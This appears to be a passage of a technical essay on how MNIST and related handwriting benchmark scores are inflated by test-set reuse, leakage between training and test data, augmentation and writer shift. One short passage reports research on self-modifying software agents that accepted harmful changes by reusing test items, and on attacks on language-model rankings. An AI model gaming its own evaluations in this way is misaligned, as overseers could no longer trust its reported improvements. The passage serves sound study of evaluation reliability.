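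Someone building a benchmark from MNIST can also choose which of its digits to use. A dataset built from digits that look clear to its maker is easier than one of the same size built from digits chosen at random. A reader can apply the formula only if the maker records how many digits they passed over and how a classifier does on them. Without those records, the error rate on the original collection could be anywhere between (1 − d) × e_kept and (1 − d) × e_kept + d.

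### Trying again on the same images

Developers can also distort a score without changing the test images, by testing many versions of a classifier and reporting only the best result. Suppose someone tests 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%. If the versions made their errors independently, the best one would average about 81 errors on 10,000 images, for a reported error rate of 0.81%. On 500 images, the best would average about 1.4 errors, for a reported rate of about 0.3%. Real versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same images, so the actual effect is smaller, but the exaggeration is still greater on a small test set.

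Keysers warned early on that readers of MNIST results should consider how many settings the developer adjusted on the test images. The same caution applies to An and colleagues' record result of nine errors, because they selected it by test score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still describes adjusting settings on test data as common practice in machine learning, and suggests that researchers think it reasonable to compare one tuned result with another.

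Reusing a test set can make scores less trustworthy even when each researcher tests only once. If hundreds of people publish their scores on the same 10,000 images and build on whatever scored best, the field as a whole may be adapting its methods to those images. Yadav and Bottou call this "testing set rot". Measuring its extent requires new images from the same source, which for most benchmarks no longer exist or never did.

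For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Their follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This suggests that the field had not been adapting to the old photographs, since the newest models would then have lost the most accuracy. The follow-up concludes that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, but nobody could check this directly because the old and new photographs were collected separately.

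### The 50,000 lost digits

MNIST allows a cleaner experiment because Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the 50,000 test digits that were never released. Researchers could not have adapted their methods to these digits beforehand, and the digits come from the same collection as the official test set and were processed in nearly the same way.

A poor reconstruction could make the recovered digits harder to classify, so Yadav and Bottou also tested LeNet-5 on their copies of the 10,000 official images. Its error rate was 0.82% on the originals and 0.81% on the copies. While refining the reconstruction procedure, they had checked it against training images only. They then trained ten classifiers on the ordinary MNIST training set and tested each on both the official and the recovered digits. This table shows seven of the results.

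| Method | Error rate on the 10,000 official digits | On the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11, another large convolutional network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| A group of three large networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

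All ten classifiers did worse on the recovered digits, but the ten results are not independent, so they are weaker evidence of rot than they appear. If the official digits are a little easier than the rest, every classifier will do better on them, including ones that nobody has tuned. If the images are independent, LeNet-5's gap of 0.26 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, while ResNet-18's gap of 0.10 points is only about 1.4. Both gaps are less certain after allowing for differences between writers. The official census digits come from 48 people and the recovered ones from other census workers, so a few unusually neat writers could account for part of the difference.

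The gaps therefore combine any harm from reuse with chance differences in which test images were drawn, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Even the largest gap, for the network with one hidden layer, is only 0.41 percentage points. LeNet-5's accuracy falls from 0.9918 to 0.9892, and both figures round to 0.99.

The classifiers ranked in the same order on the recovered digits as on the official ones, except that two neighbouring pairs swapped places. On the official digits, VGG-11 beat ResNet-18 by four images, and LeNet-5 beat a newer convolutional network by the same margin. VGG-11 and LeNet-5 both lost those comparisons on the recovered digits.

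The official digits also worked well for choosing settings. The same number of neighbours and the same support vector machine settings did best on both test sets. For the network with one hidden layer, 700 units did best on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered digits, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 performed about equally well.

### Why comparisons last longer than scores

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking of classifiers to pairing, which means testing them on the same images. Two classifiers tested this way face the same hard digits and doubtful labels. If the test happens to be easy, it is easy for both, so most of that luck cancels out in the difference between their scores.

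Only the images on which the classifiers disagree matter for the comparison. Let n₁₂ be the number that the first classifier gets wrong and the second gets right, and n₂₁ the number for which it is the other way round. The first classifier is worse, with 95% confidence, if

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √( n₁₂ + n₂₁ )

In their example, the first classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and the second makes 170. Only the first is wrong on 40 images, and only the second is wrong on ten. The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 1.7 × √50 ≈ 12, so the second classifier is clearly better. This can't be determined from the two error rates alone, 2.0% ± 0.3 and 1.7% ± 0.3.

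Repeated testing calls for a stricter threshold, since a long series of comparisons will produce some false results by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of experiments. The conclusion in the example still holds for up to 4,545 comparisons. But when the error rates are considered separately, correcting for only 50 experiments widens the first classifier's interval to 2% ± 0.5, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

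Yadav and Bottou also point out that a difference of four errors in 10,000 can be enough to rank two classifiers. This holds only if the better one correctly classifies every image the other does, plus four more. If one is right on ten images that the other gets wrong, and wrong on six that the other gets right, the difference is still four, but it would have to exceed 6.8 to rank them. The swaps between pairs of networks that were four images apart show that such narrow wins often don't last.

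Two classifiers can have the same total score but make entirely different errors. Schomaker (1995), in *Confidence limits for a recognition rate p as a function of Nsamples*, imagines two recognisers that each read half of the test characters correctly, but opposite halves. A clever combination of the two would read every character. A paired comparison requires each classifier's result on every image, which a paper that reports only a score of 0.99 does not provide.

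Pairing helps someone who is choosing between classifiers. A school that has already chosen one needs to know how many mistakes it will make, so it must rely on the absolute error rate, which becomes less certain when the test set is reused. Under the Bonferroni correction, this uncertainty grows slowly. For an error rate of 1% on 10,000 images, the interval is ± 0.20 percentage points after one experiment, ± 0.33 after 50 and ± 0.40 after 1,000. This assumes that researchers planned all the experiments in advance. If they choose each new experiment after seeing the last result, as they normally do, the correction no longer guarantees these intervals.

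### Reuse compared with a change in the data

Evidence from other fields also suggests that ordinary reuse does little harm. On Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, participants can submit many versions of a model and see their scores on a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final results of more than a hundred of these competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

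One explanation, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) credits to Arora and Zhang, is that researchers learn less from a test set than the number of attempts suggests. If an expert who knows the field but has seen no results from the test can rebuild a new model from a short description, such as "a convolutional network with these layers, trained for this long", the model cannot contain much information about particular test images.

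The reassuring QMNIST results come from researchers working in the usual way, so they may not cover an automated search that tries thousands of digit classifiers against the same images. Such a search could plausibly do more harm than 25 years of use by researchers did. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) constructs attacks on language-model rankings that succeed even when a ranking reveals only new records. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies software agents that keep changing themselves and use the same test items to decide which changes to keep. With 10,000 items, the size of MNIST's test set, one such method accepted 71 changes it should have rejected.

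Yadav and Bottou conclude that rot exists but is "far less severe than feared", and that a change in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set. Their experiment supports the first claim well, but most of the evidence for the second comes from elsewhere, above all from the photographs, where models lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy despite a careful attempt to repeat the original collection. Their own results do contain one small example, a support vector machine whose score on the recovered digits was much worse than its official score. Its settings made it sensitive to tiny differences between images, and a colleague, Bernhard Schölkopf, suggested that it was reacting to the reconstruction itself, which alters pixel values by about two units out of 256.

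The recovered digits are also a weak test of how a classifier handles new handwriting. They come from the same forms as the official ones, and about half are by the same 250 students. A classifier that keeps its score on them can read more digits by those students and by other census workers of the time, but that is much weaker evidence than a good score on digits by students whose writing is new to it.

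## How leakage and augmentation raise the score

The 50,000 recovered digits made a fair test because they were new to every classifier. Many tests on rebuilt or enlarged versions of MNIST suffer from leakage, where information about the test items reaches the model, or the people tuning it, before the test. Part of the score then comes from memorization, so the score overstates how well the classifier would do on new images from the same source.

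*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) uses the word "leakage" more broadly. Its eight types include a test set that does not represent the population in question, such as one in an autism study that leaves out borderline cases. This problem comes from the choice of test items, so it can remain even when the training and test sets do not overlap.

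### The forms of leakage

| Form | Example with digits |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | The same image of a 7 is in both the training and the test part |
| Near-duplicates | A 7 is in the test part, and the same 7 shifted by one pixel is in the training part |
| Shared writers | Some of a person's sevens are in the training part and the rest in the test part |
| Shared source digits | One image of a 7 is half of a "37" in the training part and half of a "74" in the test part |
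| Preprocessing fitted to all the data | A developer calculates the average brightness from training and test images together |
| Tuning on the test set | A developer tries twenty networks on the test images and keeps the best |

Exact duplicates most help methods that memorise. *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases* (Grother, 1993) describes the extreme case, a database with a copy of itself appended. The nearest-neighbour method could then achieve perfect recognition, even if the images were random scribbles with random labels, because it would find each test image's copy at a distance of zero and output that copy's label.

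*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular image datasets and found images shared between the training and test sets in all of them. Identical images usually made up less than 3%, and near-identical ones up to 7%. Copies raise the score only if their labels agree, because a classifier that memorizes one copy's label will misclassify a copy with a different label. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) found 464 groups of identical images filed under more than one diagnosis in a public collection of 5,318 photographs of the back of the eye.

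Fitting preprocessing to all the data is a textbook mistake that usually does little harm. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same procedure on up to 2,047 datasets and compared their AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scaling the data with figures calculated from all of it, and similar mistakes, raised the AUC by less than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test results raised it by 0.040 on average, and keeping the best of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045, though the effect of the starting points vanished once a dataset had 5,000 items. Duplicates could add more than 0.07. Roth's datasets are tables of numbers, and he leaves open whether the effects would be the same size for images.

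Whether the preprocessing uses the test labels also matters, and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) classifies leakage partly on that basis. The average brightness of all 70,000 MNIST images contains almost no information about any one of them. But someone who used all 70,000 labels to pick the 50 most informative pixels would be using the test labels to choose the classifier's inputs. MNIST's own preparation avoids this problem because it scales and centres each digit independently.

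### MNIST is clean until someone splits it again

MNIST's makers also kept each writer's digits in either the training set or the test set, and they removed the only duplicate. Yadav and Bottou found three duplicate digits in the NIST collection, of which one was in the part that became MNIST. A developer who trains on the official 60,000 images and does not tune on the official 10,000 therefore gets a test score free of leakage.

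MNIST's separation of training and test writers is lost when someone pools the images and splits them again at random. Suppose 80% of the images go into the training set, and a student who wrote only 20 digits has one in the test set. The chance that the other 19 are there too is 0.2¹⁹, less than one in a trillion. Almost every test digit therefore has another by the same writer in the training set. Random splits of EMNIST have the same problem, as do those of any dataset whose makers lost the record of who wrote what.

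Training and test sets can share writers when the claim is about data with the same kind of dependence, an exception Kapoor and Narayanan allow. A test with known writers would suit a school that trains a classifier on its students' autumn work and uses it on the same students in the spring. If a company trains a classifier once and sells it to many schools, the test writers must not appear in the training data.

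### Known writers and new ones

Two collections of digits from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul allow a direct comparison. Both are in the UCI repository, a public archive of machine learning datasets. For the first, Alimoğlu and Alpaydin (2001), in *Combining Multiple Representations for Pen-based Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked 44 people to write 250 digits each on a pressure-sensitive tablet. They used half of the digits from 30 of these people for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter as a writer-dependent test. They used the digits from the other 14 people as the writer-independent test, which they call "the important measure".

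The study trained one small network on pen movements and another on the finished image, then tried several ways of combining the two.

| Method | Accuracy on the 30 known writers | On the 14 new writers |
|---|---|---|
| Pen movements only | 98.26% | 95.26% |
| Image only | 95.73% | 94.25% |
| One larger network with both inputs | 98.67% | 97.03% |
| Vote between the two networks | 98.41% | 97.09% |
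| Mixture of experts (another network sets the weights for each digit) | 98.78% | 96.81% |
| Stacking (another network learns to combine the outputs) | 98.65% | 96.73% |
| Cascading (the image network handles only doubtful cases) | 96.02% | 96.41% |

Six of the seven methods lose between 1.3 and 3.0 percentage points on new writers. For the pen-movement network, the error rate rises from 1.74% to 4.74%. The ranking also changes, with the mixture of experts doing best on known writers and the plain vote doing best on new ones. Alimoğlu and Alpaydin conclude that stacking had learned a way of combining the networks that suited the 30 writers but did not carry over to the other 14. They also report that the differences between combination methods are not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about the exact ranking. Still, it suggests that a developer who tests on writers shared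 with the training set can choose the wrong method, whereas ordinary reuse of MNIST's test set left the rankings nearly unchanged.

The 14 new writers' handwriting may also have been harder to read than that of the 30 known writers, in which case leakage did not cause all of the drop.

The second collection allows a test without this weakness. Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998), in *Optical Recognition of Handwritten Digits*, describe digits scanned from paper forms, again with separate writers in the training and test parts. They call the writer-independent test "the actual quality measure". But the version most beginners use, *load_digits* in the popular machine learning library scikit-learn, contains only the 1,797 test images. Splitting these at random into new training and test parts puts the same writers in both.

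A course page called *Sample grouping* measures the effect using logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each after training on the other four. The average accuracy is 0.970 when the images are shuffled and 0.929 when each writer's images stay in the same part, so the error rate rises from 3.0% to 7.1%. Both versions test every image once, so neither has easier digits.

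The library's copy does not record who wrote each digit. The labels repeat the same sequence 14 times, and the page's method is to infer that each repetition came from one writer. Although this seems to conflict with the dataset's description, which gives 13 test writers, *Cascading Classifiers* (Alpaydin and Kaynak, 1998), another paper by the same pair, supports the inference. It says that the 1,797 digits came from 14 forms by different people.

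The effect would probably be smaller on MNIST. In each round of the course page's experiment, the classifier learns from about 11 writers, and a new person's 7 may look like none of theirs. MNIST's training set has more than 500 writers. Alpaydin and Kaynak's results are consistent with this. Their nearest-neighbour classifier compared the same 1,797 digits with 3,823 digits by 30 other people and got 98.0% right. That is more than logistic regression scored with shared writers. The comparison is loose because the method is different and has more training images, but a high score clearly does not require shared writers.

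Some networks also depend on known writers more than others. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested networks on Tamil characters with added blur, noise and similar damage. The strongest network had a corruption error of 0.81 whether or not the training and test sets shared writers. Another network's error rose from 0.85 with shared writers to 0.92 with separate ones, and two smaller networks also did worse with separate writers. These figures are ratios to the errors of a reference network, so they would not show any loss common to all the networks.

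### Clues other than handwriting

The largest effect on handwriting scores comes from old manuscripts. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) trained networks to identify the type of script on a page. Accuracy was about 40 to 45 percentage points higher when the training and test sets contained pages from the same manuscripts. On pieces of page with no text, a network got 73% right with shared manuscripts and 25% with separate ones, so it must have been recognising something about the manuscript itself, perhaps the parchment or the lighting. But this cannot fully explain the gap for whole pages, because removing the blank pieces or converting everything to black and white barely changed it.

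MNIST gives a classifier little opportunity to identify a writer from the image background, because NIST's black-and-white scans contain no paper texture or lighting. Photographs of worksheets would contain both. If a teacher photographs each student's sheet separately, a shadow or a crease could identify the student, and a random split would put pieces of the same sheet in both the training and test sets.

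Leakage can also turn an informative benchmark into a saturated one. In *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026), networks identified a tree's species from photographs of its bark. Accuracy was 91.9% when the training and test sets contained different trees, and 99.2% when both contained photographs of the same trees. With this leakage, two methods of combining several photographs both reached 99.9%, and design choices that had made a visible difference without it no longer did.

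### When one digit appears in several images

Leakage is also a risk in datasets that join digits into longer numbers or fractions. Making 25,000 two-digit numbers from 10,000 single digits means using each digit five times on average. If someone assembles the numbers before splitting them into training and test sets, a source digit will usually appear in both.

The chance is easy to calculate. Suppose a maker uses each source digit in r different composites, then draws 70% of the composites at random for training and leaves 30% for the test. Take one digit in a test composite. It also appears in r − 1 other composites, and each of these has a 0.3 chance of missing the training part. With thousands of composites, the draws are almost independent, so

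probability that the digit is absent from training = 0.3^(r − 1)

| Uses of each digit, r | Test digits absent from training | Two-digit test composites with both digits in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 49% |
| 3 | 9% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.002% | more than 99.99% |

The last column is the square of the chance that a single digit image is in the training set. When each digit image is used five times, only about one test composite in 60 contains an image the classifier was not trained on.

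If a dataset maker picks source digits at random, with repeats allowed, some digits will be used more often than others. If each digit is used λ times on average, the chance that a test digit doesn't appear in the training set is about e^(−0.7λ). For λ = 5 this is 3%, which is small but higher than if every digit were used exactly five times.

Leakage can greatly raise the score of a method that memorises. For example, a program might cut a composite into single digits and give each the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. If the dataset's maker pasted the digits in unchanged, every test digit with a copy in the training set is at distance zero from that copy and gets the right label. At r = 5, only 0.81% of test digits are new, so if the program misreads 3% of new digits, its measured error rate is 0.0081 × 3% ≈ 0.024%. The paper would report a per-digit accuracy of 0.9998,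 but the accuracy on new digits would be 0.97.

A nearest-neighbour method that compares whole composites gains less. For the number 37, one training image may match the 3 exactly and another the 7, but neither matches both. The effect on neural networks is harder to predict, since they learn general shapes and can also memorise particular images.

Other experiments confirm that the gain depends on a model's capacity to memorise. When Roth put duplicates of 10% of the data in both the training and test sets, decision trees and nearest neighbours gained most consistently. Naive Bayes, which stores only summary statistics for each class, gained least consistently. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) sorted purchases into categories by their descriptions. Having identical descriptions in both sets raised the accuracy of its word-based models by 0.8 to 8.6 points. A rule that always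 chose the most common category, regardless of the description, gained almost nothing.

Leakage can raise scores on plain MNIST digits only slightly. LeNet-5 misreads 0.82% of the official test digits without having trained on any of them, so memorizing the whole test set could raise its accuracy only from 0.992 to 1. A model could therefore score 0.99 without leakage on composites whose digits are clear and easy to separate. Leakage can raise the score more when the task is harder, for instance because the digits touch or the program has to find them first, so a high score on such a task is impressive only if the test digits were not in the training data.

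### Split first, then assemble

The remedy is to change the order of the steps.

1. Divide the source digits by writer, after removing any duplicates.
2. Assemble the training composites from the training writers' digits and the test composites from the test writers' digits.
3. Set some of the training writers aside for validation before assembling, and choose the settings on composites of their digits.
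4. Make altered copies of the training composites only, and calculate averages and other preprocessing figures from the training part only.

MNIST's official training and test sets have no writers in common, so the maker of a derived benchmark can build its training set from one and its test set from the other. For any other split, the maker can use QMNIST's records of who wrote each digit to keep the writers separate. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise recommends grouping each source record with everything derived from it before splitting any dataset.

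Separating the writers after the composites are assembled is much harder. If Anna and Ben each wrote one digit of a composite, both must go on the same side of the train-test split. If Ben also shares a composite with Carla, she must go on that side too. With thousands of random pairings among a few hundred writers, these links soon connect practically everyone. The only solution is to assign each writer to a side and discard every composite whose writers are on different sides. With 70% of the writers on the training side, that discards 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of two-digit composites. Wagstaff's postcodes and cheque amounts avoid this problem because each one uses a single person's digits.

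If a dataset comes without records of its source digits, anyone with the images can still check for copies. *Model validation in machine learning* lists near-perfect matches between training and test items as a sign of leakage. For composites, the check has to compare single digits, because a search for duplicate composites would find none even if the training and test sets shared digits.

### Altered copies on both sides of the split

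Augmentation means making extra images by altering existing ones, for example by shifting, tilting, scaling or bending them. If a developer does this before splitting the data, versions of the same original end up in both the training and test sets. The formula for composites also applies here. If each original has four versions and 70% of all versions go into training, the chance that a test image has no other version of its original in training is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

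Sourav and colleagues list published results on the eye photographs that show how much accuracy may depend on whether augmentation comes before or after the split. One study augmented 5,318 photographs to 21,272 before splitting and reported an accuracy of 0.961. Another split first and reported 0.861. Sourav and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the second study used only 1,841 hand-picked photographs. Their own models, with duplicates removed and the split made first, averaged 0.913.

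Three recent experiments compared the two orders on the same data, though none of them used images of digits:

- *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks* made artificial examples of rare kinds of network attack. Doing so before the split raised the accuracy of three classifiers by 7.4 to 9.1 percentage points. Macro F1 rose by even more, 0.14 to 0.17, because most of the artificial examples belonged to rare classes, which macro F1 weights as heavily as common ones.
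- *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* used MixUp, which blends two items into a new one. When some blends contained test items, macro F1 was 27 to 33 points higher than when the blends came from training items alone. This was a deliberately bad procedure on a small group of participants, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.
- *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification of long social media* cut long posts into pieces and duplicated pieces from rare classes. Macro F1 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was 0.960 when this came before the split and 0.670 when it came after. For logistic regression, the two scores were 0.686 and 0.658.

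In the third experiment, XGBoost scored far higher than logistic regression on the leaky test but almost the same on the clean one. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern when they rechecked research on predicting civil wars. Complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression easily, but their advantage disappeared once the leakage was removed.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field, with 294 affected papers in total. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only known cases, and the survey cannot show what share of all papers is affected because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors.

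Gains in percentage points are hard to carry over to MNIST, where a classifier may have less than one point left to gain. The share of the gap to a perfect score that leakage closes is a more useful measure.

| Data and method | Leaky score | Clean score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen digits, pen movements only (accuracy) | 0.983 | 0.953 | 63% |
| Pen digits, image only (accuracy) | 0.957 | 0.943 | 26% |
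| Scanned digits, logistic regression (accuracy) | 0.970 | 0.929 | 58% |
| Bark photographs (accuracy) | 0.992 | 0.919 | 90% |
| Depression screening, text and images (macro F1) | 0.822 | 0.521 | 63% |
| Social media posts, XGBoost (macro F1) | 0.960 | 0.670 | 88% |
| Social media posts, logistic regression (macro F1) | 0.686 | 0.658 | 8% |

The share of the gap to perfect accuracy that leakage closes varies too much to yield a correction factor. If leakage closed 60% of that gap for a digit classifier with a true error rate of 1%, the measured error rate would be 0.4%. Accuracy would rise only from 0.990 to 0.996, but that is more than the MNIST record improved between 1998 and 2003.

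### Augmentation that lowers the real error rate

Augmentation is legitimate when a developer applies it after the split and only to the training images. A classifier trained on the same 7 in several positions and at several angles depends less on exact pixels. The test images are unchanged, so a better score on them is a real improvement. Augmentation helped a network reach an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST in 2003, and it still works on much harder images. *ForAug* (2025), which composes new training pictures from existing ones, reports gains of up to 6 percentage points on ImageNet.

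Badly chosen alterations can lower accuracy, however. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) added 2,400 altered chest X-rays to a training set in steps of 240. Some were tilted by 45 degrees, and others were cropped, rescaled or higher in contrast. Test accuracy fell steadily, by an average of 24.75% across the models. The paper attributes the fall to overfitting. Another possible reason is that real chest X-rays are rarely tilted that far, so the models were learning from images unlike any in the test.

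An altered digit must also still match its label. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, rotating a 1 by 90 degrees turns it into the fraction bar of MNIST-Fraction, and mirroring a 2 produces a shape that isn't a digit.

### Altered copies in the test set

Developers with few images may be tempted to augment the test set too. *Food Origin Authenticity Using Deep Learning and Citizen Science*, a study of banana photographs, explains that splitting the originals alone would have left only a few test images in each class. It also acknowledges that altered copies are not independent test samples.

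Augmenting the test set can make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. With five errors on 500 images, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. If the developer makes ten versions of each image and the classifier fails on every version of the same five digits, it makes 50 errors on 5,000 images, and the formula gives 0.8% to 1.3%. The interval is less than a third as wide, but the test set contains no new digits and the effective sample size is still 500.

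If the developer alters the training images in the same way, this distorts the score a second time. The test then consists largely of kinds of changes the classifier was trained on, so the score depends on how well it handles the developer's alterations as well as handwriting.

Altered test images have two sound uses. In test-time augmentation, which Sourav and colleagues used, the program classifies several versions of an image, averages the results and gives one answer, so each original counts once. A robustness test such as *uTHCD-C* damages the images on purpose and reports the errors separately, to show how much a given amount of blur or noise increases errors.

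### What altered copies cannot teach

Augmentation makes a classifier tolerant only of the changes its designer chose. Shifting, tilting, zooming and bending all move ink that is already there. They never add a stroke, so they cannot turn a plain 7 into one with a bar across it. Grother noted that crossed 7s were far more common among NIST's students than among its census workers. Stretching also cannot join the two upright strokes of a 4 with an open top.

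If the training set has a few crossed sevens, augmentation can multiply them. That may help, because some neural networks represent a pattern only weakly when they see few examples of it, as Grother pointed out. But a hundred altered copies of three people's crossed sevens are still based on how those three people cross a 7. A designer could also write a program that draws bars across plain sevens. The designer would first have to know that some students cross their sevens, and would learn that from the students' handwriting, not from MNIST's score.

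## What happens when the writers and the paper change

A classifier can score 0.99 on a large test with no leakage and still misread a class's worksheets, because the worksheet digits come from a different source. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. MNIST's test cannot measure the effect of such a shift, because its training and test digits come from the same two groups of people, who filled in the same kind of form.

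### What can differ between two sets of digits

People differ in how neatly they write and how far their digits lean. They also learn different ways to form digits; many Europeans, for example, put a bar across the 7. A pencil leaves a thin grey line and a felt-tip pen a thick black one, and squared paper puts printed lines behind the digits. A scanner and a phone camera turn the same ink into different shades of grey. Software then has to cut each digit out of the page, and it may cut off a tail, include part of the neighbouring digit or miss the digit altogether.

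All of these change what the images look like. The frequency of each digit can change too, and the effect of that is easy to calculate. If π_d is the share of digit d in use, and e_d is the classifier's error rate on that digit, then

total error = π₀e₀ + π₁e₁ + … + π₉e₉

The classifier that misreads one 8 in ten and nothing else has an error rate of 1% on equal numbers of each digit. The answers to the eight times table, from 8 to 80, contain 19 digits, three of them eights, so its error rate on a correct set of answers would be 1.6%. No mix of digits can raise the overall error rate above the rate for the worst digit, which here is 10%. A change in the images can, because it alters the error rates for the individual digits, and a developer can find the new rates only by testing on the new images.

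### The 1992 test on high school students

NIST ran a large test of this kind before MNIST existed. According to *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992), NIST sent 29 organisations the census set as optional training material, and later sent them the students' characters without labels. Twenty-six returned results. None had seen the test images beforehand, but nobody supervised them during the test.

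The two groups filled in the form in different circumstances. The Census Bureau sent it to 3,400 of its field workers, and 2,100 returned it completed. The students filled it in as a short exercise during maths and science lessons. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that the workers who replied were the more motivated ones, and that the students' attitude was closer to that of the public filling in a census form.

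The 46 systems that attempted digits had error rates from 1.56% to 20.72% on the students' digits, and 24 of them were below 5%. One person who read the first 10,000 digits without seeing the labels, at about two a second, got 1.57% wrong. A typical system's error rate was therefore about three times this person's, though the best system's was about the same.

Some of the person's 157 errors may be disagreements with the people who checked the labels. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1992), in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training*, explain that NIST's program first classified each student's digit, and people then checked up to 1,024 images from the same class on one screen. On a screen full of fours, a checker may accept a doubtful digit that the same person would call a 9 if it appeared alone. Writers also sometimes copy the wrong digit,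 or write an ambiguous one on purpose, "for reasons that have to do with being human". Wilkinson, Garris and Geist therefore argue that an accuracy figure for separate characters is meaningless unless people have read the same characters.

Because participants could train on whatever they liked, the scores do not isolate the effect of moving from census workers to students. Results from two companies come closer. Kodak entered two versions of one system that differed only in their training data. The version trained on the census set had an error rate of 4.7%, and adding crossed sevens to the training data lowered it to 4.1%, or about 390 fewer errors on 58,646 digits. If the whole gain came from sevens, and about a tenth of the digits were sevens, the added data fixed roughly one in every 15 of the students' sevens. The German company AEG repeated the test after the conference with its own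 training data instead of the census set, and its error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%.

The organisers did not want anyone to choose a product based on these results. Their only recommendation to buyers was to "use your own application-specific data" and test thoroughly in a realistic setting. They also warned that systems might perform differently after only slight changes in the data's source.

### Were the students' digits harder, or only unfamiliar?

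A classifier may do worse on new digits because they are hard for any classifier, or because its training data contained nothing like them. Patrick Grother of NIST separated these causes by training and testing on both groups in every combination. He divided 500 writers from each group into ten blocks of 50. To test within a group, he trained on nine blocks and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each block. To test across groups, he trained on 450 writers from one and tested on all ten blocks of the other. No test included a writer from the training data. The classifier was a relative of the nearest-neighbour method in which every training digit counts towards the result, and closer ones count for more.

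| Trained on | Error rate on census workers' digits | On students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| 450 census workers | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 6.8% ± 0.4 |
| 450 students | 3.5% ± 0.3 | 3.8% ± 0.5 |

The ranges are standard deviations across the ten blocks. The classifier trained on census workers' digits had an error rate 5.1 percentage points higher on students' digits than on census workers' digits. When trained on students' digits, it still got 3.8% of the students' digits wrong, so about 2.1 points of the rise come from harder digits. The other 3.0 points come from training on the wrong group, and better training data would have avoided them.

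Grother concluded that the student set is more diverse and general than the census workers' set, because a classifier trained on the student set did about equally well on both. But that classifier made twice as many errors on the census workers' digits as one trained on those digits, so the students' digits were not a complete substitute.

His results for letters show that switching to a different group of writers can raise the error rate even when the new images are no harder. For capitals, each classifier did better on the group it was trained on. The one trained on census workers had an error rate of 14.2% on census workers and 19.4% on students, while the one trained on students had an error rate of 16.5% on students and 19.3% on census workers. Small letters gave the same pattern, with error rates of 19.6% and 19.2% when the training and test writers came from the same group, and 23.5%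 and 25.9% when they came from different groups.

Grother was not convinced that the writers explained the difference between the census and student digits. NIST had cut out the census workers' digits with an older program that could not separate touching digits. From 500 forms containing 65,000 digits in each group, NIST obtained 53,449 usable digits from the census workers and 58,646 from the students. If the missing census digits resembled the students' difficult ones, the census set may look clean partly because the program discarded messy digits.

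The missing digits could have made a large difference. Suppose NIST had kept about 5,200 more census digits, enough to match the number of student digits. If the classifier had misread a quarter of them, its error rate on the census set would have risen from 1.7% to about 3.8%, the same as on the student set. A quarter is a lot, but it is conceivable for digits that had run into their neighbours. Kodak's result does point to the writers as one cause of the gap, because the program had no obvious reason to discard crossed sevens in particular. The rest of the gap could come from the writers, the program or both. A school faces the same uncertainty when a classifier does badly on its worksheets. It would need different training data if the handwriting is the cause, or better software if the digits are badly cropped.

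### How MNIST took this shift out of the score

MNIST's makers mixed the two groups, which removed this shift from the test. This was sensible for comparing learning methods. Under NIST's arrangement, a method could lose because its training data had no crossed 7s, which is weak evidence of how well it learns from the examples it does get.

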